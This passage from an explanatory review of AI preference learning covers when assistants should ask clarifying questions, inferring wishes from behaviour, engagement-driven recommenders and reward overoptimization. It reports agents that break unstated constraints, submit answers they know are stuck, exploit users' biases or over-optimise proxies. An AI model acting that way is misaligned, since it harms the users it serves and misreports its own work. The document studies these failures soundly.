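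In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, some rival methods chose clarifying questions by how much uncertainty each would remove, which can favour a useless question. Learning whether our email user reads her mail on a phone or a laptop removes some uncertainty about her, but it may not affect what to do with a newsletter. With GPT-5.4-mini, these methods came close to REVOIR's accuracy but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications when the first answer was final. When users could correct an answer afterwards, a version of REVOIR on a smaller model needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

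In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage over fixed confidence thresholds, which developers have to tune for each task. In four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative, and it scored up to 1.36 utility points higher when questions carried a high penalty.

### Uncertainty that a question cannot remove

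Horvitz's rule treats a probability the same whether there is a lot of data behind it or hardly any. In *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistant's response should depend on why it is uncertain. If it has little data about this user in this situation (epistemic uncertainty), it should ask. If it has plenty of data and the user's choices vary from day to day (aleatoric uncertainty), it should take a reversible action the user is likely to want and stop looking for a single answer.

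A home assistant, for example, sets the lights to bright or dim each evening, and as far as it knows, the user is equally likely to want either. The right setting is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0.7, and asking first subtracts 0.2. Choosing without asking is worth 0.85 on average and asking is worth 0.80, so the assistant shouldn't ask if only tonight matters. But if the user always wants the same setting, one answer improves every evening by an average of 0.15, and by the second evening the total gain exceeds the 0.2 lost by asking. If her wishes vary from night to night, tonight's answer doesn't help predict tomorrow's, and asking every evening would lose 0.05 each time.

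Asking can still help when there is real variability in what she wants, because she may know what she wants tonight. If the wrong lighting were worth only 0.2, say because she had a migraine, an answer would be worth 0.4 and the assistant should ask, even though it would have to ask again tomorrow. An and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that an assistant facing real variability ask only when the consequences are substantial. If she has no preference between the two settings, an answer is worth nothing even tonight.

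A user's choices can also look variable because the assistant can't observe what they depend on. Someone might want the blinds closed only when she's working at a screen. If the assistant can't see the screen, her choices look random to it. Asking for her general preference won't help, but asking "Are you working on the screen right now?" will. An and colleagues suggest choosing the question based on what information is missing, and waiting instead of asking when a sensor is temporarily unreliable. They also suggest that an assistant check whether its uncertainty is still shrinking, and stop asking when it isn't.

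An and colleagues propose this but report no experiment. They draw on research into related problems, such as predicting where pedestrians will walk. The two kinds of uncertainty are probably harder to tell apart with preferences, because there may be only a few observations for each situation.

### When the rule's inputs are wrong

Horvitz's rule gives the best choice only if its utilities and probabilities are right, and both are guesses. If every unwanted deletion has a value of 0, losing a discount code counts as being as bad as losing a tax form. If losing the form is actually four times as bad, deleting it by mistake has a value of −3 on the same scale, and the threshold for deleting it rises from 0.89 to 0.97. An assistant that uses one set of utilities for all mail will be too cautious about deleting newsletters or too willing to delete messages from the user's accountant.

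The probabilities may be badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often things happen. Suppose the assistant gives a group of messages a 92 per cent chance of being unwanted when the true share is 80 per cent. It will delete them, for an expected utility of 0.80, although asking would have been worth 0.89. Deleting also hides the mistake, because she never gets to say that she wanted the message. An assistant could check its calibration by occasionally asking about messages it would normally delete, though this would mean some extra interruptions.

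Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested whether AI models follow a rule of this kind. Their subject was robots diagnosing their own failures, not preferences, but the decision has the same form. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question to a human costs 3. The human is right 80 per cent of the time, unhelpful 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, then

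expected cost of acting = 11 − 10p

expected cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

The robot should ask if p, the probability that it is right, is below 0.59. At 40 per cent, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80 per cent, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The threshold is very sensitive to the penalty for asking a question. It is 0.82 if the penalty is 1 and 0.24 if the penalty is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

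Pathak and Krishna gave these penalties to open vision-language models, which take both images and text. A fourfold change in the penalty for asking a question did not affect how often the models asked. In a wider test of six models, their stated confidence did not predict whether their diagnoses from images were right. Their apparent caution also depended partly on the order of the options. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent. When the models did ask, though, a single answer raised their accuracy to 70–81 per cent, about as good as the simulated human.

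Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence. That is good advice where someone can check the answers. It is harder to follow for one person's preferences, because a personal assistant may have few confirmed cases to measure its accuracy on.

People also give wrong or careless answers. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) had agents estimate their adviser's reliability as they received suggestions. In a simulated game of tag, an agent that got no suggestions averaged −10.7 points. One that always followed a poor adviser did worse, at −13.7, and one that learned how far to trust the same adviser did better, at −8.0. For agents that request suggestions, the researchers propose both a penalty for each request and a cap on the total. The cap is a crude but useful safeguard if the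 designer misjudges the penalty.

### Do language-model assistants ask when they should?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 database and software tasks and had human annotators remove three to five pieces of information from each or make them vague. For example, one database request asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". An agent could get the missing details through a tool that stood in for a human colleague. Another language model ran the tool and answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps.

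The table gives the results for the 150 database tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Share of gaps resolved by asking | Share of questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
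| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The models passed 67 to 85 per cent of the software tasks when they had all the information, but no more than 9.4 per cent when they had to ask for what was missing. The two GPT models mostly asked too little. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions failed to get the missing information. In some of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of uncertainty wouldn't have been enough in those cases, because the model had already identified the problem and still didn't ask.

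The size of the drop is partly due to the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without help, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so it could resolve a respectable 61 per cent of the gaps and still fail most tasks. The shares of gaps resolved are more informative, and on software tasks no model resolved more than 36 per cent. When Claude could read a database task but not explore the database, it resolved only 11 per cent of the gaps, so an assistant that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs to know.

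Huang, Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment with newer models in October 2026 (*AM-Bench*). They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools, for 20,160 runs on 48 tasks. In different versions of each task, they left out or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent may do.

Agents asked for clarification in 31.8 per cent of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9 per cent when the constraints were missing. Without the constraints, they finished the work about 77 per cent of the time, as often as with full information, and broke at least one unstated constraint in every run they finished. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since an agent may have no sign that a constraint exists. But when the instructions mentioned constraints and left their scope unclear, agents still asked in only 5.8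 per cent of runs, and fewer than half of the runs respected the constraints. The threshold rule recommends the opposite, at least where breaking a constraint does lasting harm, as reading out a secret can.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by substituting the results that the same model and harness achieved when given full information. They estimated that answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, and from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing. How readily an assistant asks also depends partly on the harness. With the same five models, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6 per cent of runs, averaged over the incomplete versions, while agents in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent.

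More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, working without their method, asked very few questions once they raised its reasoning effort above "low". They suggest that it spent the extra effort improving its answer rather than checking whether it had understood the request. Telling a model to ask isn't enough either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

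There is less evidence from real users. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own figures show that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. The comparison doesn't show whether it asks at the right moments.

Training appears to help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and passed more tasks, and training on database work also improved its software work. Ignoring the final reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of addressing a gap. With a penalty of 0.3, the threshold would be 50 per cent. In setting the penalty, the trainers were deciding how much an interruption matters,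 as were the users who adjusted LookOut.

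## How well does behaviour show what people want?

An assistant that asks more often still has to estimate what its user wants, mostly from watching what she does. To infer her preferences from her behaviour, it has to assume something about how she makes choices. The email assistant couldn't have learned its assumed deletion rates from her deletions, because it needed those rates to interpret the deletions.

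### One record of behaviour, many possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action by how well it serves her goals, and the planner, which contains all her good sense and biases, turns those goals into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any set of goals, some planner would have produced that behaviour.

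Suppose our email user deletes every shop newsletter and keeps every message from her accountant. Here are four explanations.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant serving those goals would do |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters gone, accountant's messages kept | Always picks the best action | Delete newsletters, keep the accountant's messages |
| Newsletters kept, accountant's messages gone | Always picks the worst action | Keep newsletters, delete the accountant's messages |
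| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit, whatever her goals | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Useful discounts and the accountant's messages | Judges newsletters too hastily | Keep newsletters with useful offers and the accountant's messages |

All four predict the same behaviour, so another year of email wouldn't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, whatever the assistant does, there are possible goals under which it falls short by at least half the largest shortfall that any combination of actions and goals could produce.

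Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one, even though it is absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three are barely longer than that. The first needs only a record of what she does and an instruction to score those actions at 1 and all others at 0. The second adds a minus sign to the goals and another to the planner. The fourth is longer because it has to specify how haste distorts her judgement, by how much and for which messages.

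A common version of this rule halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of length. If the sensible explanation is 20 bits longer than an absurd one, it starts out about a million times less likely, and watching her longer can't change that because both fit her behaviour perfectly. Reversing the signs also works on the sensible explanation, giving a woman who wants to miss discounts and lose her accountant's messages but is bad at it. This version takes about as long to describe as the original.

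The results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational.

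Yet people constantly infer each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example that would normally be too obvious to write down: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that isn't a good thing.

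Preference learning can still work despite this result, but designers have to add assumptions about how people choose, because the data can't supply them. They usually do so without comment. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer and make more mistakes when they value two options almost equally. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant could separate a user's goals from her anchoring bias because they had given it a model of that bias.

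Asking her also requires an assumption, since an answer is one more piece of behaviour. The assistant has to assume that she understood the question and meant what she said, which is usually safer than the assumptions about deletions. According to *What does an imperfect agent want?* (Armstrong, 2016), the advantage of answers is that they are genuine data and don't require people to know their own goals perfectly. The drawback is that a system scored on the answers has a reason to influence them.

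### Why unlimited data would not be enough

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an AI system would need in order to do better than the person it learns from. He imagines giving a system unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must then find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real systems have much less to work with, but he considers it far from solved.

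Suppose the email user always leaves her tax reminder until two days after the deadline, then pays a penalty. A perfect model of her behaviour predicts this, and an assistant that copied her would pay the penalty too. To help her, the assistant has to treat the delay as a mistake. But a model in which she wants to file late predicts her behaviour as well as one in which the delay is a mistake, so testing both on more data about her behaviour won't show which is right.

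Christiano considers the model of human error the central part of inferring what people want from their behaviour, because it determines which behaviour the system should keep and which it should correct. Most existing error models just add randomness to otherwise sensible choices. He doubts that an adequate model of error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, and suspects that progress in cognitive science may show that the question has no well-defined answer.

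A simple model of human error is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. It probably isn't good enough for designing a city or running a company. An assistant that only has to sort mail as its user would doesn't need a model of her mistakes, because it can imitate her. It does need one if she wants it to handle a tax reminder better than she does.

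### When more engagement means less value

Recommender systems face this problem on a large scale because they learn mainly from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she wants more, when she is hoping he will move the bowl. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

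In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her considered self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. Once she has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but impulse can still carry her on to the next one, with probability m. Kleinberg and colleagues call this last quantity "moreishness". On average,

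items per session = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × m/(1 − m)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers the ones she watches after she would rather have stopped. She anticipates both, so she doesn't visit if the total value is negative. With v = 3 and W = 1, the results look like this.

| Content | q | m | Items per session | Value to the user |
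|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

Session length doubles in both the second and third rows, but the value to the user doubles in one and halves in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two cases. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until they reach 15 items, and then the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people sometimes delete an account they had been using heavily.

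Moreish content can be good for her if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as m rises from 0 towards 1. With q still at 0.80, she is best off when m is about 0.55, where she watches 6.2 items and gets a value of 11.5. A platform that maximised session length would have her watch 19.7 items, for a value of zero.

Engagement can be misleading even when people aren't acting on impulse, if they need longer to get what they came for. For example, a series of instructional videos might hold someone's attention when one short video would have been enough. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal when no content strongly tempts people to keep going and all of it is about equally valuable.

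The platform in this model is run only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour and would occur even without advertising. The model depends on the normative assumption that what people want on reflection is what they really want. Most people would accept this for potato chips, but it is less obvious for someone who says she ought to watch documentaries and then enjoys her evening watching something else.

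### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether engagement on Twitter differs from users' stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

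Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so on politics, at least, usage and stated preferences conflicted.

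The study compared the ranking with a feed from followed accounts, which rules out the explanation that people see angry tweets simply because they follow angry accounts. But it covers one platform at one point in time, more than three years ago, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The overall result also doesn't support the claim that the ranking served people worse than no ranking.

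Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 users of the same platform, by then renamed X, in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They compared users' stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts a user followed tended to match the user's values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended not to match, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

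Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't, presumably to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post could therefore get more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this mechanism causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. Their measure also differs from asking people what they want to see, since someone who values kindness may still want to read about a war.

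### Using rare signals to interpret common ones

One remedy is to stop treating every kind of engagement as approval. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats a post's value to the user as a hidden quantity, and likes, replies and clicks as evidence about it. To work out what each of these indicates, the method relies on a rare signal with a clear meaning, such as pressing "don't show me this". Designers then need to assume rational behaviour only for this signal, which serves as an anchor for interpreting the others.

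Suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the posts they don't value, and never on posts they do value. If they press it on 1 per cent of the posts they reply to, half of those posts must be unwanted. If they press it on 0.1 per cent of the posts they like, only 5 per cent of those are unwanted. A designer who didn't know the 2 per cent figure could still work out that a post the user replied to is ten times as likely to be unwanted as one she liked.

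The calculation fails if the anchor depends on more than the value of the post. Someone angry enough to reply may also be more likely to press the button, which would make replies look worse than they are. Milli and her co-authors ran their method on Twitter with millions of users, but they judged its validity qualitatively, so their work doesn't establish that the method left users better off.

Surveys are another source of explicit evidence. They produce far less data than engagement does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check when engagement can be trusted. If a change lengthens sessions but lowers satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less. It could also ask people how much time they had meant to spend. The user in the third row of the table above meant to watch 5 items and watched 10, and the platform could use the 5 extra items to estimate m at about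 0.83. Minimising regretted time would be a poor goal in itself, because the easiest way to do it is to drive people away.

Platforms can also learn what users want from their own design choices. If many people leave when a platform suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse, since someone who is still interested will carry on.

A third approach is to ask people for a judgement before temptation arises. Milli's thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), uses an economic model in which a person first chooses a menu and later picks from it under temptation. If she picks chips whenever they are available, her picks can't show that she would rather not have had the option, but choosing a menu without chips over the same menu with them does. Milli proves that comparisons between menus are enough to recover the preferences she has before temptation, if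 she correctly anticipates that temptation. The number of comparisons needed grows a little faster than the square of the number of items, or a little faster than the number of items if an approximation is enough. On a video service, the equivalent might be asking someone in the morning what she would like to find there in the evening.

Explicit preferences have their own problems. In the 2025 Twitter study, Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each participant most wanted, out of about twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but it became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A version that used hostility to break ties avoided this, but it added a goal of the researchers' own. The pool of tweets was small and half of it had been chosen for engagement,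 so a platform with a much larger pool might get a different result.

### The practitioners' reply

Some engineers who build recommenders find this criticism hard to apply. People would clearly rather have personalised recommendations than a random selection, so in that sense the systems already serve them. A team can't tell whether a change is an improvement without a way to measure how well recommendations match users' interests, and few people rate what they watch or use the controls they are given. A subscription service also has a financial reason to offer what people will keep paying for. If it recommends the uplifting documentaries subscribers say they want and more subscribers cancel, it isn't obvious that the change has made them better off.

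The measurement problem is real, and the Twitter results partly support this reply, since people rated the personalised feed slightly higher overall. But doing better than a random selection is a low standard. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user in the third row keeps coming back because the platform is still worth 5 to her, although it used to be worth 10. She would come back at any value above zero, so her continued use shows only that she is better off than with nothing. Some people try to switch off their recommendations because they spend longer on a site than they want to, and for them the recommendations may not meet even the low standard.

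Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already predict people's survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. This progress in measurement is encouraging, but retention is itself a form of behaviour, so it may not show that people are getting what they want.

### Is it dangerous to learn someone's biases?

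Everything so far suggests that a system needs a model of people's mistakes to work out what they want. But Gorman and Armstrong warn that such a model can do more harm than knowledge of people's values. To achieve its goal, a system that has learned only someone's values has to offer her something she wants, while one that has learned only her irrationalities can exploit them and give her nothing in return.

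In one simulation, a recommender picks one video a day from 1,000 and aims to get the user to watch it to the end. Her chance of finishing it depends equally on how well the video fits five preferences and how well it plays on five irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. Only the fit with her preferences benefits her. A video with a value of zero is worth as much to her as whatever she would otherwise have been doing.

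A recommender with full information about a viewer got her to finish about 77 per cent of videos but left her worse off, at −2.4. One that chose the video she would like best got her to finish only 46 per cent but left her at about +3. Recommenders that started with partial information and aimed for finished videos all left her worse off than no video would have. Of these, the one that had information about her preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that had information about her irrationalities did the most. As they learned the rest from her behaviour, both approached −2.4.

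One toy simulation can't support Gorman and Armstrong's conclusion that knowing people's irrationalities is more dangerous "whatever the power and knowledge of the AI". All the harmful recommenders in it had the wrong goal, and the early difference between them follows from the assumption that only satisfied preferences benefit the user. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, which was designed to help, gave better advice because it estimated its users' biases. Armstrong had suggested in 2016 that modelling irrationality automatically might be the best way to establish what people want. Gorman and Armstrong's warning is more convincing for a company that earns money from viewing time, since it could use a model of a user's weaknesses either to correct for them or to manipulate her.

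### Applying a true preference in the wrong place

A system can also mishandle a preference that the user has stated plainly and still holds. Assistants with memory store facts such as "likes jokes and emojis" and supply them to the language model in later conversations. The model then has to decide whether the preference is relevant to the request.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested in September 2026 whether eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, could tell when a stored preference should guide an answer. In each of its 1,227 pairs of situations, the preference and the request stayed the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0 to 92.0 per cent of pairs, and handled both situations correctly in only 3.6 to 18.3 per cent.

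The models did better when they could choose from four prepared replies, getting both situations right in 23.6 to 66.4 per cent of pairs. But they could often recognise the right response without producing it. In at least 71.8 per cent of the pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, its own written answers used the preference in both situations.

In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the ordinary coffee when choosing from prepared replies, but when answering in its own words, it told him to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Lu and colleagues count this advice as a failure, but someone who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might agree with it. The benchmark depends on judgements about how firm a preference is, and Lu and colleagues used language models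 to write the situations and score the answers. Two human annotators did agree almost perfectly on a sample of 200 pairs, after some revisions. The scoring was also strict, counting even implicit reliance on the preference as use and excluding answers that hedged between two options.

Models sometimes apply a user's preferences where they don't belong, and these mistakes are clearer in formal letters. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a user's stored preferences and asked them to write to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. GPT-5.2 applied 41 per cent of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 per cent. One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and a letter to an insurance agent introduced the customer as Rambo. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so poor memory wasn't the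 cause. Switching on explicit reasoning, in the models that allowed it, increased both appropriate and inappropriate use of the preferences.

Adding memory can make an assistant worse. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, reports that memory systems lowered scores by 26 to 61 per cent and that existing fixes helped only a little.

Instructions help in some cases. When Yoon and colleagues told the models to leave out unsuitable preferences, Gemini's rate of misuse fell from 86 to 13 per cent, while its use of suitable ones fell by only about four percentage points. GPT-5.2's rate of misuse was still 22 per cent. In the newer benchmark, a stricter prompt cut Claude Opus 5's misuse from 11.5 to 3.6 per cent when it chose from prepared replies, but had less effect on answers models wrote themselves. Jokes are obviously unsuitable in a letter to a tax official, but in everyday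 requests the reason to set a preference aside may be a passing remark, such as one about who else is coming to dinner.

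## Why does the option that scores best on an imperfect model disappoint?

A booking assistant that scores a hundred hotels and books the top one will usually overestimate how much the traveller will like it. The top hotel normally ranks first partly because she would like it and partly because the model overrates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it will be disappointed by that much on average.

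Suppose the hotels' true values to the traveller follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's errors are independent and have the same spread. A score is the true value plus the error, so the variances add up to 2 and the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score at about 3.5. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, which makes the winning hotel's true value about 1.8.

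That is still a good choice, since a hotel picked at random is worth 0 and the best of the hundred averages 2.5. But if booking without asking makes sense only for a hotel worth more than 2.5, an assistant that trusts the exaggerated raw score will book when it should have asked.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". With normal distributions, the adjustment pulls each score towards the average:

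adjusted estimate = average + (score − average) × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

For the hotels, the fraction is 1/2, so the winning hotel's score drops from 3.5 to 1.8 and the surprise disappears. The assistant still books the same hotel, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged.

Shrinking the scores can change their order when some are noisier than others. Suppose one hotel scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25. The first score shrinks by half to 1.5 and the second by a fifth to 1.6, so the assistant should book the second hotel.

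An assistant that ranks options by expected utility under an accurate posterior has already made this adjustment, but one that ranks by a point estimate hasn't. The adjustment depends on knowing how large the errors are. If the assistant believes their standard deviation is 0.5 when it is 1, it will shrink the winner's score only to 2.8, and the traveller will still get 1.8.

The spread of true values can be estimated from the options' scores. If a hundred scores have a variance of 2 and their errors have a variance of 1, the true values must account for the other 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article a year later. This method estimates quantities such as the spread together with the individual values. The curse is milder when one option is clearly better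 than the rest, since errors then seldom decide the winner. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced their figures for this effect after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern held.

### Errors that more search makes worse

With 10,000 hotels instead of 100, the winner would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. The disappointment grows, but the traveller still gets a better hotel by searching longer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this holds whenever the true values and the errors are normal and independent. If people get less of what they want as a system searches harder, the errors must have some other structure.

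Often, a pattern holds for ordinary options but breaks down for extreme ones. For example, an email assistant might learn to write summaries from examples of 50 to 150 words, where the user preferred the longer ones. Its reward model scores a summary of L words at L/100. The summary's actual value to her is L/100 − (L/200)², which also rises from 50 to 150 words.

| Words | Score | Value to the user |
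|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| 600 | 6.0 | −3.00 |

With this reward model, a system limited to 200 words would serve her well, but one that can write 600 would do serious harm. More examples of 50 to 150 words would hardly reduce that harm.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an earlier classification of its causes, in which the optimiser's curse is "regressional" and a failure on unfamiliar options, like this one, is "extremal". A "causal" failure can occur, for example, when length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer makes it longer but no better. An "adversarial" failure requires a system that deliberately manipulates the measure, which they thought their own models were too weak to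 do.

### Leaving out something people value

A proxy reward can also fail because it omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad this can get. Their model describes the world by a number of attributes that a person cares about, and makes these assumptions:

- her utility is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- a resource limit, continuous and rising in every attribute, prevents her from having more of everything;
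- the robot's proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but leaves at least one out;
- the proxy never changes, and the robot pushes it as high as it will go.

Under the theorem, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed for every such proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because trades that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile.

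Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so they use the sum of those two as the proxy. Suppose the recommender starts at 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and community well-being, and that none of the four can fall below zero.

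| Revenue + engagement (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 12.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 14.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real, so the problem is easy to miss in a short trial. By the end, the optimiser loses 1.9 points of utility to gain about 0.1 on the proxy. The damage stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero here. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute with no such floor nearby.

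The theorem would not apply if the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, since any gain on the proxy would then be a real gain. But it would have to control many things that nobody has listed for it. People could also change the proxy along the way, for example when the feed reaches the second row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once.

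*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it includes every attribute people care about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small mistake in the proxy can be enough. In its example, reaching a goal brings a large reward but commits the agent to a long unrewarded stretch afterwards. If the goal is worth 100 and the stretch lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields an average of about 0.1 a step. If the proxy's only error is to add a reward of 5 a step for standing at a point on the way to the goal, the agent will stay there forever.

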